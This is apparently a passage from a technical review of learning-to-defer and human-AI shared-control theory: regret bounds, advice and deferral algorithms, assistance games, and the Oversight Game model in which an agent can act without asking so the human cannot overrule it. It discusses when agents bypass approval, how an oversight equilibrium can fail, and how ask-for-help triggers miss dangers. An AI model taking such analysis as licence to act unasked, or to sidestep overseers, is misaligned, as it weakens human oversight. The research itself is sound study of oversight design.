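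Because human control and handovers add costs, the better driver should not always take over. Suppose a machine is driving when fog raises its expected cost to 0.5 per step. A human's expected cost would be only 0.1 per step, but human control adds 0.2 per step and each handover adds 0.15. If the fog lasts one step, switching to the human and back would bring the total to 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the machine, so the machine should keep control. If the fog lasts three steps, the totals are 1.2 with the human and 1.5 with the machine, so the human should take over.

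The algorithm doesn't know in advance how the members behave or how the environment responds. It sees every state, who had control and what they did. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It estimates how often each member takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each next state.
2. It puts a margin of error around every estimate. The margin shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.
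3. It works backwards from the last step of the episode. In each state it picks the member with the lowest expected cost, using the most favourable probabilities that the margins allow.

The margins are wide at first. The margin around a member's habits in one state limits the total difference between two sets of probabilities, which can never exceed 2. With 100 states, three actions, two members and 95% confidence, the margin after 100,000 ten-step episodes is about 1.5 if the algorithm has 100 observations and 0.15 if it has 10,000.

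Optimism makes the algorithm try members it knows little about. If a member does worse than hoped, the new observations narrow the margin. The loss on each try is roughly proportional to the margin, so n tries lose about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is close to 2√n. This is where the √T in the theorem comes from. With S states, A actions and M team members, regret over T steps against the best switching policy is at most of order

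L√(ASMT) + LS√(AT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the price of learning how the members behave, and the second is the price of learning the environment.

If the team loses at most 1 per step, the bound for ten-step episodes and the sizes above is about 1,980 × √T, ignoring constants. This bound is smaller than the team's maximum possible loss only after about 3.9 million steps.

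The two layers help most when several teams face the same environment. Whenever any driver steers left, the algorithm learns what happens on the road after a left turn, which is useful for every other driver. It still has to learn each driver's habits separately. For ten such teams, the combined regret bound is about 7,900 × √T. Running the standard UCRL2 algorithm separately for each team, and treating each pair of state and previous driver as its own state, gives a bound of about 28,000 × √T.

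Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane road with obstacles. Each run had 20,000 episodes of ten steps, or 200,000 steps in all. Each cell of the road carried a penalty of 0, 2, 4 or 10, depending on what was in it. The simulated human judged these penalties with random errors of size 2.

If those errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a driver choosing between a cell with no penalty and one with a penalty of 2 picks the wrong one about 24% of the time. The error rate falls to 8% for a penalty of 4 and about 0.02% for a penalty of 10. The driver therefore avoids nearly all the worst collisions but keeps making small mistakes.

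The human alone and the machine alone each had linear regret, as does an agent that always defers. If the best switching policy outperforms one of the drivers by an average of 0.5 per episode, leaving that driver in control leads to a regret of 10,000 over the run. The algorithm's regret grew more slowly, in line with the theorem. In a further test with ten teams, sharing data about the road gave the algorithm an advantage over those that ignore the structure of the problem.

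No real drivers took part. The theorem assumes that each person behaves the same way whenever the same state recurs, so it doesn't account for the effects of fatigue or practice unless the state records them. Balazadeh and colleagues also leave out differences in reaction time and the possibility of a human operator wanting to take over without being asked.

Later work has changed who makes the final decision and what information the algorithm receives. In a 2024 model, the algorithm recommends actions to a human, who may refuse them. Three papers from 2026 study streams of questions in which the algorithm often receives no information about whether its own answer was right, or what an advisor would have said.

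### When the machine can only advise

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting with the usual roles reversed, where the machine gives advice and the human always acts. On each step, the machine either recommends an action or stays silent. The human follows a recommendation with probability θ, which may depend on the state and the action. If the human doesn't follow it, they choose among the remaining actions in their usual proportions.

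The best recommendation may therefore differ from the best action. Suppose a driver would normally stay behind a slow lorry, which is worth 0. Overtaking is worth 1, but the driver follows advice to overtake only 10% of the time. Leaving at the next exit is worth 0.8, and the driver follows advice to leave 90% of the time. Recommending the exit yields 0.72 on average, while recommending overtaking yields 0.1.

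The benchmark is the best advice policy for that human, and the machine sees each state, its own recommendation, the human's action and the reward. If it already knows the environment and the human's habits, it only has to learn θ. The theorem then says that, with high probability, the number of episodes in which its advice is more than ε worse than the best is at most of order

L²S²A/ε².

With ten steps, ten states and three actions, this is 30,000 episodes for ε = 1 and 3 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. The maximum total reward in an episode is 10.

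This guarantee limits how often the machine falls short, and it implies a regret bound even though it isn't one itself. Over K episodes, the episodes where the machine falls short lose at most L each, and the others lose at most ε each. Choosing ε to balance the two sums gives regret of order K^(2/3).

The algorithm first assumes that the human follows every recommendation, then lowers its estimate of θ when the human refuses. This estimate is optimistic only if greater compliance never lowers the best achievable reward. This condition fails for people who react against advice, although Chen and colleagues state it as a general property of their model. For example, a driver might choose at random between a good road, worth 1, and a bad road, worth 0, and never follow a recommendation. Under the model's formula, recommending the bad road makes this driver take the good one every time. If the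 driver followed half of all recommendations, no advice could raise the average reward above 0.5. The condition does hold if recommending an action never makes the human less likely to take it, so the guarantee is sound for such people.

Constant advice is annoying, so Chen and colleagues also impose a penalty β for each recommendation. The machine then makes a recommendation only when doing so, followed by the best advice from then on, yields at least β more reward than leaving the human alone for the rest of the episode. It therefore makes few recommendations to experts or to people who ignore its advice.

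A machine that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the human needs on the order of L³SA/ε² episodes to find a good advice policy, where L is the number of steps per episode. Finding good policies for every fee β at once takes on the order of L⁵SA/ε² episodes, which is 100 times as many when L is 10. To do this, the machine first explores where its model is most uncertain, ignoring reward, and then computes a policy for whichever fee the user prefers.

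### Advisors who come and go

In online learning to defer, a machine receives a stream of separate questions and either answers each one itself or passes it to an advisor. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that classifies items with the help of several advisors, only some of whom are available at any time and whose accuracy may change.

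The machine gets very little feedback from each round. If it answers, it observes whether it was right, but a wrong answer doesn't reveal the correct class. If it defers to an advisor, it observes whether that advisor was right and what the advice cost, but nothing about the other advisors.

The benchmark is the best fixed linear rule in hindsight. Such a rule scores every class and every advisor with a weighted sum of the question's features, then selects the available option with the highest score. The questions and the advisors' schedules may follow any pattern fixed beforehand. The correct class must be drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the question and any other recorded circumstances.

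The algorithm adjusts its scoring rule after each round. To keep learning about options that look poor, it picks an option at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, capped at one half. It gives more weight to the results of options it was unlikely to choose, so that its estimates of the options are correct on average. For example, a result from an option with a 1% chance of selection gets a weight of 100.

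Expected regret is of order T^(2/3) when the agent makes random choices at a rate of t^(−1/3). Those choices add about 1.5 × T^(2/3) in total, and noise in the updates adds regret of the same order. Exploring less would reduce the regret from random choices, but the weights would grow and make the updates noisier. At a rate of t^(−1/2), exploration would add only about 2√T, but the noise would add regret of order T^(3/4).

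The algorithm minimises a smoother substitute for the number of mistakes. The theorem also assumes that a single rule in the class gives the best possible value of this substitute on every round, not just the best value overall.

Dang and colleagues also prove a rate of √T under a stricter condition. Under the true probabilities, each class's score is its probability of being correct, and each available advisor's score is 1 minus their expected cost. One option's score must make up at least 1 − 1/√T of the total, which is 99.9% when T is a million.

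Under this condition, the machine has almost no reason to defer. The scores of the classes add up to 1 and an advisor's score is at most 1, so no advisor's score can exceed half the total. The dominant option must therefore be a class, and the scores of all the available advisors together can total only about 0.001. This means the faster rate applies to questions that the machine could learn to answer almost perfectly, with advisors who are nearly always wrong or absent. For realistic advisors, the proved rate is T^(2/3). No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because the problem includes ordinary bandits as a special case.

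In one experiment, the machine sorted 100,000 Reuters news stories into four classes with the help of three simulated advisors. At the start, each advisor was always right about stories from two of the classes and guessed among all four for the rest. Their availability and expertise then drifted, so that the advisor that had been right about the first two classes ended up being right about the other two. The penalty was about 0.09 for using a correct advisor and 1 for using a wrong advisor or giving a wrong answer. Over five runs, the machine mostly chose advisors that were right about the story, and its accuracy rose. It used a different step-size rule from the one in the theorem, so the result supports the general approach more than the bound.

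### When the advisors have a queue

A human advisor who is busy with one question cannot start on the next. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) adds a queue to account for this. A language model answers each query and reports one of K confidence levels. In the experiments, the model answers each query 20 times, and the confidence level is the share of answers that agree. The system either accepts the answer or sends the query to advisors, who are always right but may take a while.

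The system learns whether an answer was correct only after it defers the query and an advisor handles it. Its benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows the model's true accuracy at every confidence level and faces the same queue.

That policy compares the expected loss from a mistake with the loss from adding one more query to the queue. Suppose a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and a review adds 0.25. If advisors respond at once, the system should accept answers at every level where the model is more than 75% accurate. In the main experiments, each waiting query also added 0.03 per round, and the advisors finished a query in only 35% of rounds. The accuracy needed for acceptance then never exceeds about 69%, and it falls as the queue gets longer.

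Pessimism is needed because a few early correct answers can otherwise make a system permanently overestimate the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right half the time at some level. There is a 25% chance that the first two answers reviewed are both correct. A system that relies on those two reviews accepts the next answer and gets no label, so its estimate never changes. It then loses 0.25 on every later query at that level.

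The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues therefore uses the lowest plausible accuracy. With a horizon of 100,000 rounds and immediate reviews, a perfect record in ten reviews counts as an accuracy of only 25%. The system accepts answers at that level after 49 correct reviews in a row. Squaring the horizon to ten billion rounds raises the required number of reviews to 91.

These reviews are wasted if the model is reliable, but an algorithm can't avoid them if its regret is to grow more slowly than every power of T whatever the true accuracies are. Suppose the true accuracy is 90% and the threshold is 75%. A model with an accuracy just under 75% would produce an equally good record over n reviews with probability roughly e^(−0.072n). Wrongly trusting such a model adds regret proportional to T, so the probability of doing so has to be about 1/T, which requires about (log T)/0.072 reviews.

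The table applies this calculation to immediate reviews at T = 100,000.

| True accuracy of the model at this level | Reviews needed | Cost of these reviews beyond accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 159 | 24 |
| 80% | 1,644 | 82 |

Regret grows as K log T when every accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, and the constant gets larger as the accuracies get closer to the threshold. When advisors respond immediately, the algorithm's regret matches this lower bound in the long run. A slow queue delays the labels, but the number of waiting queries is bounded, so the delay adds only a bounded amount of regret for each level.

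Without any assumption about gaps, regret is of order √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. If an accuracy differs from the threshold by g, it takes about 1/g² reviews to determine which side it is on, and each review may add g to the regret, so larger gaps lead to less regret. A gap much smaller than √(K/T) also adds little, even if every decision is wrong. The worst case is a gap of about √(K/T). With 21 levels and 100,000 queries, that gap is about 1.4 percentage points and the bound is about 1,450, ignoring constants.

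At levels below the threshold, the benchmark policy also defers whenever the queue is short enough, so reviews at these levels cause no regret. The system keeps deferring such queries for as long as it runs.

Saketos and colleagues tested two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical questions. On the medical questions, agreement between answers was a weak guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A system that treated agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of a slightly less cautious variant of the algorithm. This variant had the lowest regret in all six comparisons, as little as a quarter of the regret of the version in the theorem. On the mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide, the system that relied on it did about as well as the theorem's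 version over 100,000 queries.

### Correcting the advisor's answer

All the methods so far use an advisor's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), also released in October, lets the machine adjust it. Suppose the machine predicts tomorrow's temperature with an average squared error of 4. An advisor's forecasts are always 3 degrees too high, with a further random error of variance 1, so their squared error averages 10. The fee for asking is 0.5. A machine that has to use the forecast unchanged should never ask. If it can subtract 3 degrees, the average squared error falls to 1. Adding the fee gives 1.5, which is 2.5 less than the machine's average error without the advisor.

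The stronger benchmark reflects this by choosing the best advisor and the best correction on each round. It makes this choice before any answer arrives, using the true probabilities of outcomes and answers given the current circumstances. The correction comes from a limited class of functions, which in the experiments were cubic polynomials in the difference between the advisor's forecast and the machine's own. In the temperature example, never asking has no regret against the best rule that uses answers unchanged, but linear regret against this benchmark.

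The machine sees the true outcome on every round, so it can always assess its own forecast, but it sees an advisor's answer only if it consults that advisor. This creates a milder trap. The machine's early corrections to an advisor's answers are poor, so a useful advisor seems not worth consulting at first. If the machine stops consulting that advisor, it also stops learning how to correct the advisor's answers.

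The algorithm deals with this by limiting how much harm the early corrections can do to its judgement:

- It fits a correction for each advisor to that advisor's past answers, and mixes it with a correction fitted to all the advisors together. The mixture shifts towards whichever has predicted better.
- It estimates how good each advisor will be after correction. Purchases made in circumstances it knew little about count for less, so a few bad early results cannot dominate the estimate.
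- It buys an answer if the advisor could plausibly be worth the fee, given what it still doesn't know.

With high probability, regret over T rounds is of order √T × log T, a bound of about 14,000 at a million rounds, ignoring constants. The corrections account for very little of this. When the noise has variance 1, learning a constant bias from n answers leaves an average squared error of about 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically, reaching about 10 after 10,000 answers. The √T comes from deciding which answers are worth requesting, for much the same reason as in the switching model.

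The theorem assumes that two models are correct. The first is that, for each advisor, one fixed formula gives the best correction in all circumstances. The second is that the expected errors of the machine's own forecast and of the best corrected forecast are both linear functions of features the machine can observe. The theorem also assumes that errors and disagreements stay within known limits, and that asking an advisor does not affect the outcome. This last assumption is plausible for weather forecasts, but less so when the advisor is a doctor whose opinion influences the treatment.

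Montreuil and colleagues compared the method with seven others that use advisors' answers without correcting them, on one synthetic stream and three based on weather data. It had the lowest cost on all four, beating the next best method by about 7% on data from Jena in Germany, 1.7% on data from Delhi and 2.7% on each of the other two. When the fee for an answer on the Jena data rose to 50 times its original level, the method went from buying answers on 96% of rounds to 0.1%. A simpler rule for choosing advisors did equally well on three of the streams when given the same corrections, so most of the gain seems to come from correcting the answers. The advisors were statistical models and simulated sensors, whose biases may be steadier than people's.

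### Rates and assumptions

The rates in the table leave out constants and, except in the last two rows, logarithmic factors.

| Source | Guarantee | Benchmark | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balazadeh and colleagues | Regret L√(ASMT) + LS√(AT) | Best switching policy for the team | Episodes restart; finitely many states; every member has fixed habits |
| Chen and colleagues | At most L²S²A/ε² episodes with advice more than ε below the best | Best advice policy for that human | Episodes restart; environment and habits known; advice never makes an action less likely |
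| Dang and colleagues | Regret T^(2/3), or √T if one class is nearly certain and the advisors are nearly useless | Best fixed linear rule with hindsight | Class depends on recorded circumstances; one rule is best on every round by the substitute measure |
| Saketos and colleagues | Regret K log T with clear gaps, and √(KT log T) without | Best policy that knows the model's accuracy and has the same queue | Advisors always right; the model's accuracy at each level stays fixed |
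| Montreuil and colleagues | Regret √T log T | Best advisor and correction on each round, chosen before seeing the answer | One correction formula per advisor; expected errors linear in known features; asking does not affect the outcome |

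## What changes when the human also adapts to the agent?

Almost every theorem so far assumes the advisor's policy is fixed, so an agent that has learned it can rely on it for the rest of the run. But people change their behavior as they work with a machine, partly in response to what it does.

Some overseers may get out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues, in a study discussed in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered only three months before and three months after the change and wasn't randomised, so a different mix of patients could also explain the drop.

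Overseers also change how they supervise. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

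### Regret when the human reacts

Suppose a machine and a doctor read scans together, and each day one of them leads. After a day without practice, the doctor gets worse both at reading scans and at checking the machine's work. The table shows the quality of the day's results.

| | Machine leads today | Doctor leads today |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor led yesterday | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Machine led yesterday | 0.5 | 0.3 |

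A machine that always leads scores 0.5 a day. Letting the doctor lead on any one of those days would have scored only 0.3 that day, so the machine has no regret in the ordinary sense. Yet if the doctor had led every day, the daily score would have been 0.7.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in such cases, because it scores every alternative on the history that the agent's own actions produced. An agent can even lower its regret by provoking reactions that make all the alternatives look bad. Their replacement, policy regret, compares the agent's results with those of a policy followed from the start, including how the other party would have reacted to that policy. The machine that always leads has a policy regret of about 0.2 per day, or about 200 after 1,000 days.

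No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the human's reaction to an action may last forever. For example, a user might permanently give up on an assistant because of its first action, which has the same effect as Kosoy's trap.

If the human's behaviour depends only on the last m steps, the agent can repeat each choice for a batch of steps and judge it by the average result. Only the first m steps of a batch reflect the previous choice. Arora and colleagues prove that batching turns an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T into one with policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps with m = 1, each batch lasts 100 steps and the policy regret bound is about 20,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) applies policy regret to tasks with states, where the other party responds to the learner's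 whole policy.

Another approach is to assume that the human's habits drift slowly. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the human's action probabilities in any state change by a total of at most about T^(−α) from one episode to the next, where T is the number of episodes. The agent's regret is then at most of order T^(1−3α/7) or T^(1/4), whichever is larger.

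Over a million episodes, limiting the change in the human's habits to 0.001 per episode corresponds to α = 1/2 and a regret bound of about 52,000, ignoring constants. The human could still reverse a habit completely within 2,000 episodes. With a limit of 0.000001, α is 1 and the bound is about 2,700. If α is 0, habits may change by a fixed amount in every episode. Radanovic and colleagues show that achieving sublinear regret is then computationally intractable, assuming that a standard problem called learning parity with noise is hard.

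Their agent knows the environment and sees the human's whole policy after each episode. The bound is on ordinary regret, so it has the weakness that the scan example shows. They therefore add a condition that limits how much a poor human policy can hurt a team whose agent plays well. Under this condition, low regret brings the team's reward close to a fixed fraction of the best possible. One version of their algorithm also changes the agent's policy gradually, because a person might react badly to sudden changes.

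### A human who is still learning their own preferences

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who doesn't yet know which action they like best. In each round the human suggests an action, and a robot carries out that action or a different one. Only the human sees the reward.

The robot's task would be easy if the human already knew the best action and only made random mistakes. Take the earlier advisor who chooses slot machine A 70% of the time and the worse machine B 30% of the time. A robot that always plays the machine suggested most often so far loses at most about $2.40 in total, however long it runs, while a robot that copies each suggestion loses six cents per play.

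The same robot can fail with a human who is learning. Suppose the human knows that B pays 60 cents on average but has no experience of A, and always suggests the machine with the better record. If A happens to pay badly in its first few plays, the human starts suggesting B. Once the robot also switches to B, the human learns nothing more about A, and the pair earns 20 cents a play less than A would pay on average, forever.

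Chan and colleagues' main positive result shows how to avoid this. The human only needs to suggest the action with the highest average reward to date more often than any other. The robot keeps trying every action, but less and less often, and otherwise plays the one the human has suggested most often. The pair's average regret per step then goes to zero.

Regret can grow more slowly if the human's suggestions reveal enough about the rewards. Some people follow a "win-stay, lose-shift" rule, repeating a machine that has just paid and otherwise switching. Alone with machines A and B, such a person plays B a third of the time and loses about 6.7 cents a play compared with always playing A. But each suggestion also reveals whether the last play paid, so a robot that knows the rule can run any bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. The pair can then achieve regret of order log T, even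 though the person learns poorly alone.

Chan and colleagues also calculate that the robot needs at least 8 bits of information from the human's suggestions to pick the best of 1,024 actions with at most a 10% chance of error.

In simulations with four machines and 50 plays, a robot helping a win-stay, lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. When the robot wrongly assumed that the human already knew the best machine, four of the five types of learner did worse with its help than without it. The simulated humans were all simple programs, so the experiments don't show which rule real people follow.

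### Learning what an action means

A robot can interpret win-stay, lose-shift suggestions because it knows the rule behind them. In the repeated assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant sees the human's action but not the current goal, and both the human and the assistant have to learn what the human's actions should mean.

The goals may follow any sequence that does not depend on what the two parties do. Write θ_t for the goal in round t and r_t for the shared reward, between 0 and 1, that the parties actually receive. For a fraction α, their assistance regret is

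α × max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r_t,

where the maximum is over all fixed pairs of a human policy π_H and an assistant policy π_A.

A cook and a helper work in a kitchen too noisy for talking. A customer orders bread, soup or salad. The cook hears the order and reaches for either the flour or the onions. The helper sees this and heats the oven for bread, boils water for soup or washes lettuce for salad. Both get a reward of 1 if the helper prepares for the right dish, and the cook's reach earns nothing by itself. Out of 100 orders, 60 are for bread, 25 for soup and 15 for salad.

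| What the cook and the helper do | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Both take flour to mean bread and onions to mean soup | 85 |
| Both take flour to mean soup and onions to mean bread | 85 |
| Each follows a different one of these conventions | 0 |
| The helper ignores the cook and always heats the oven | 60 |

Either convention works equally well, so the difficulty is settling on the same one. An action can also be worth taking just for its value as a signal. Suppose the cook can stand at the sink to indicate salad, but this wastes time and reduces the reward for that order by 0.3. The pair then earns 0.7 on each of the 15 salad orders, raising the total to 95.5.

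The theorems set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. With only flour and onions as signals, this benchmark is about 54, so a helper who ignores the cook beats it. The guarantee therefore requires little communication in games where one response is usually right.

### How the two parties coordinate

Only the human sees the goals, so the human does most of the planning. The human's algorithm uses past goals to work out a good pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, and the human follows theirs. The assistant has to learn its policy from the rewards, using a separate bandit algorithm for each human action.

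The assistant has to learn again whenever the plan changes, so the human's algorithm changes plans only about √T times. An assistant that has to adapt to p changes has regret of order √(pT). Setting p to √T gives T^(3/4), the rate Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 changes and a regret of about 32,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

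The rate improves to √T if the human and the assistant can announce changes. Before the game, they agree on a random string of human actions and a code for the assistant's policies. To announce a new plan, the human plays the string and then the code for the assistant's new policy. In the kitchen, over a million orders, the string has 40 actions and the code for the policy takes about four more. The chance that the string ever appears by accident is at most one in a million.

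A thousand announcements would take about 44,000 rounds. The bound on the regret from relearning after a thousand changes is about 420,000, including the factors for the number of actions and the logarithm. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, but it is an open question whether the parties can reach this rate without first agreeing on a code.

These theorems assume that the human, like the assistant, follows a prescribed procedure. A cook, for example, would have to run an optimisation algorithm and occasionally reach for flour and onions 44 times in a set order. The results therefore show what the pair can achieve if both follow their procedures, but they give no guarantee if the human adapts in some other way.

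The 63% limit comes from computational difficulty. With k signals, the assistant can use at most k different responses, so the pair has to find the k responses that together suit the most goals. Adding one response at a time, always the one that helps most, reaches at least 63% of the best value. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that beating this fraction is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this to learning. Unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee regret of order T^(1−c), for any c above zero, against a larger fraction in every game. This obstacle matters only in large games. The helper in the kitchen has just nine possible policies, so the cook could compare them all.

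### When the goals respond to past play

Suppose the customers know how likely the cook and the helper are to take each action, and order whichever dish the kitchen is most likely to get wrong. The kitchen can get a dish right more than half the time only if the helper usually prepares for that dish after one of the two signals. The helper can usually prepare for only one dish after each signal, so the customers can always find a dish that the kitchen gets right at most half the time.

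In hindsight, a fixed convention that ignores the rarest dish would have been right for at least two thirds of the orders. Regret is therefore at least (2/3 − 1/2)T = T/6, or about 167,000 over a million orders. With M human actions and more than M goals, the lower bound is (M−1)T/(2M+2).

This bound measures regret against the full reward of the best pair. Under the 63% benchmark, the kitchen would need to get only 42% of the orders right here, which it might still do. But with four signals and five dishes, the best convention is right at least 80% of the time, and 63% of that is slightly more than half, so regret is linear even by the more lenient measure.

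### The Oversight Game

An agent and a human can also adapt to each other in deciding when the human should step in. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this decision with a fixed pretrained system that proposes an action at each step. The agent either plays, which carries out the proposal, or asks. At the same time, the human either trusts or oversees. The human can replace the proposal or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so the human cannot overrule an agent that plays.

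In one experiment, the penalty is 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If the proposed action leads into lava and the human can correct it, both parties receive the following reward on that step, excluding a small per-step penalty.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Overman and Bayati prove that more autonomy for the agent does not harm the human under two conditions:

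- The game has a potential, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a party's own expected reward whenever that party alone changes policy.
- The rest of the human's expected reward, which the potential leaves out, does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

If switching from asking to playing in some state does not make the agent worse off, it does not make the human worse off either. The human's gain is the agent's gain plus the change in the part of the human's payoff that the potential leaves out, and neither term is negative.

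The second condition fails if the human benefits from being asked. Suppose the human is a doctor and the agent gains 2 by playing, but each request gives the doctor practice worth 3. When the agent stops asking, the doctor loses 1 overall.

A shared reward satisfies both conditions but makes the theorem trivial, because any gain for the agent is then a gain for the human. If each party's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1−γ), which is 4 for κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

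The guarantee also holds the human's policy fixed. In the lava example, if the human trusts the agent, the agent raises both their rewards from −50.1 to −50 by switching from asking to playing, but both still end up in the lava.

Another theorem covers shared rewards that penalise unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If at least one pair of policies is completely safe, the safe pair with the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing is an equilibrium among safe pairs, meaning that neither party can reduce this penalty by changing policy alone while keeping the pair safe.

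In the lava experiment, the pretrained system had learned its route before the lava appeared, and the simulated human could correct it only by choosing a safe action at random. The agent and the human learned separately from the shared reward. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end the agent asked and the human oversaw on about 28% of steps.

Overman and Bayati also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one in the role of the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 test tasks, the agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. The copy in the human role oversaw at 99.8% of risky points and 2.7% of safe ones. Both copies learned from the same reward, so the experiment shows that two programs can learn to coordinate, but it does not test how a person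 would respond to the agent.

None of the theorems bounds regret. The table has a second equilibrium, in which the agent plays and the human trusts. If only one of them changes its choice, the pair loses another 0.1 and still doesn't avoid the harm, so it can stay in this equilibrium and lose 49.8 more than necessary each time it meets the lava. If it keeps meeting lava, its regret against the best pair grows linearly even though it is in equilibrium.

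A regret bound would also count the losses incurred before reaching equilibrium. The closest result compares the finished safe policy with the pretrained system. If no correction reduces the expected reward for the original task by more than ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1−γ), or 5 when ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. This bound excludes losses during training, such as those from stepping into the lava.

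## How do these results bear on the design of a shared-control agent?

The designer of a shared-control agent first has to choose which policy to measure the agent's regret against. If the agent sees its rewards, and the advisor avoids permanent damage and sometimes acts optimally, the designer can use the optimal policy, as Kosoy does. If the advisor may make fatal mistakes, or the agent sees no rewards, it is more realistic to use the advisor's own policy, as Plaut and colleagues do. If every mistake is recoverable, the best switching policy is an adequate benchmark.

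It helps to test a benchmark on useless agents, such as one that always defers, one that does nothing and one that falls into a trap on its first step. If any of them scores well, the designer needs a further requirement, such as a limit on requests.

### Which actions can the agent take without asking?

An agent can learn from its own recoverable mistakes, so a designer can reserve the advisor's time for actions that might do permanent damage. Such actions may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, the steps in which an AI agent runs a command, sends a message or otherwise uses software. Only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about these would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions, whereas Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before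 every action by default.

However, the 0.8% comes from Claude's own judgement of each call in isolation, and reversible actions can add up to permanent damage. For example, an agent can safely delete either a file or its backup as long as the other still exists. A rule applied to each action separately would let the agent delete both without asking.

### When does asking pay?

Suppose that a trap reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit on every remaining step, that 5,000 steps remain, and that asking loses the agent 0.07 units in fees and missed reward. If the intended action leads to a trap with probability p, taking it loses 5,000p units on average. Asking is therefore better if p is above 0.07/5,000, or 1.4 in 100,000.

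| Steps of reward that a mistake would cost | Asking pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 in 1,000 |
| 500 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.4 in 10 million |

The first row also applies to a recoverable mistake that takes ten steps to undo. With discounting, the effective horizon replaces the number of remaining steps, so the threshold is constant throughout the run.

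The calculation assumes that the advisor never enters the trap, and it leaves out the information the agent gains by asking. If each answer saved half a later request on average, the net loss from asking would be 0.035 and the threshold would halve.

An agent can rarely establish from its own experience that a risk is this small. After n harmless trials of an action, it can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3/n. To show that the risk is below 1.4 in 100,000, it would need about 214,000 trials, and it has only 5,000 steps left. So it has to rely on what the advisor knows, or on what it already knows about similar actions.

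The rule also allows more risk as the end approaches, because the agent then has less reward left to lose to a trap. An agent that always faces a risk just below the current threshold never asks, and it has about a 47% chance of being trapped within the 5,000 steps. About half of that chance falls in the last 100 steps. Raising the threshold this way makes sense if only the reward during the run matters. If the trap is the death of a patient, the harm is just as great on the last step, so the designer should keep the threshold fixed. With a threshold of 1.4 in 100,000 at every step, the total risk is at most about 7%.

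### What should trigger a request?

The agent doesn't know the risk of a trap, so each algorithm uses something it can compute to decide when to ask. Kosoy's agent checks whether its hypotheses disagree, and Plaut and colleagues' agent measures how far it is from states it knows. Cohen and Hutter use the value of a plan in the worst plausible world, and Ebtekar and Cohen use a related pessimistic estimate. In the settings where mistakes are recoverable, Balazadeh and colleagues use optimistic confidence bounds and Saketos and colleagues use pessimistic ones.

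| Trigger | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among hypotheses | A list of complete models that includes the true one; an advisor who never enters a trap | If the true model is missing, the others may all approve a fatal action |
| Distance from known states | An accurate measure of similarity; advice that carries over to nearby states | A dangerous state looks familiar; with many dimensions, the agent asks on most steps |
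| Worst-case value | World models that include the true one; enough caution to keep the bad ones in play | The agent shuns harmless novelties or asks far too often; the exact calculation is infeasible |
| Confidence bounds | Many comparable cases with feedback; recoverable mistakes | An optimistic agent tries a fatal action once; old data mislead when people or tasks change |

A designer can combine two triggers and have the agent ask the advisor when either one fires. The extra requests take time and may reduce reward, but they add no risk of permanent harm if the advisor avoids traps. Combining the triggers helps less if both tend to miss the same cases. For example, a danger nobody thought of may be missing from both the list of models and the features the agent uses to measure similarity.

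### A trigger learned from human feedback

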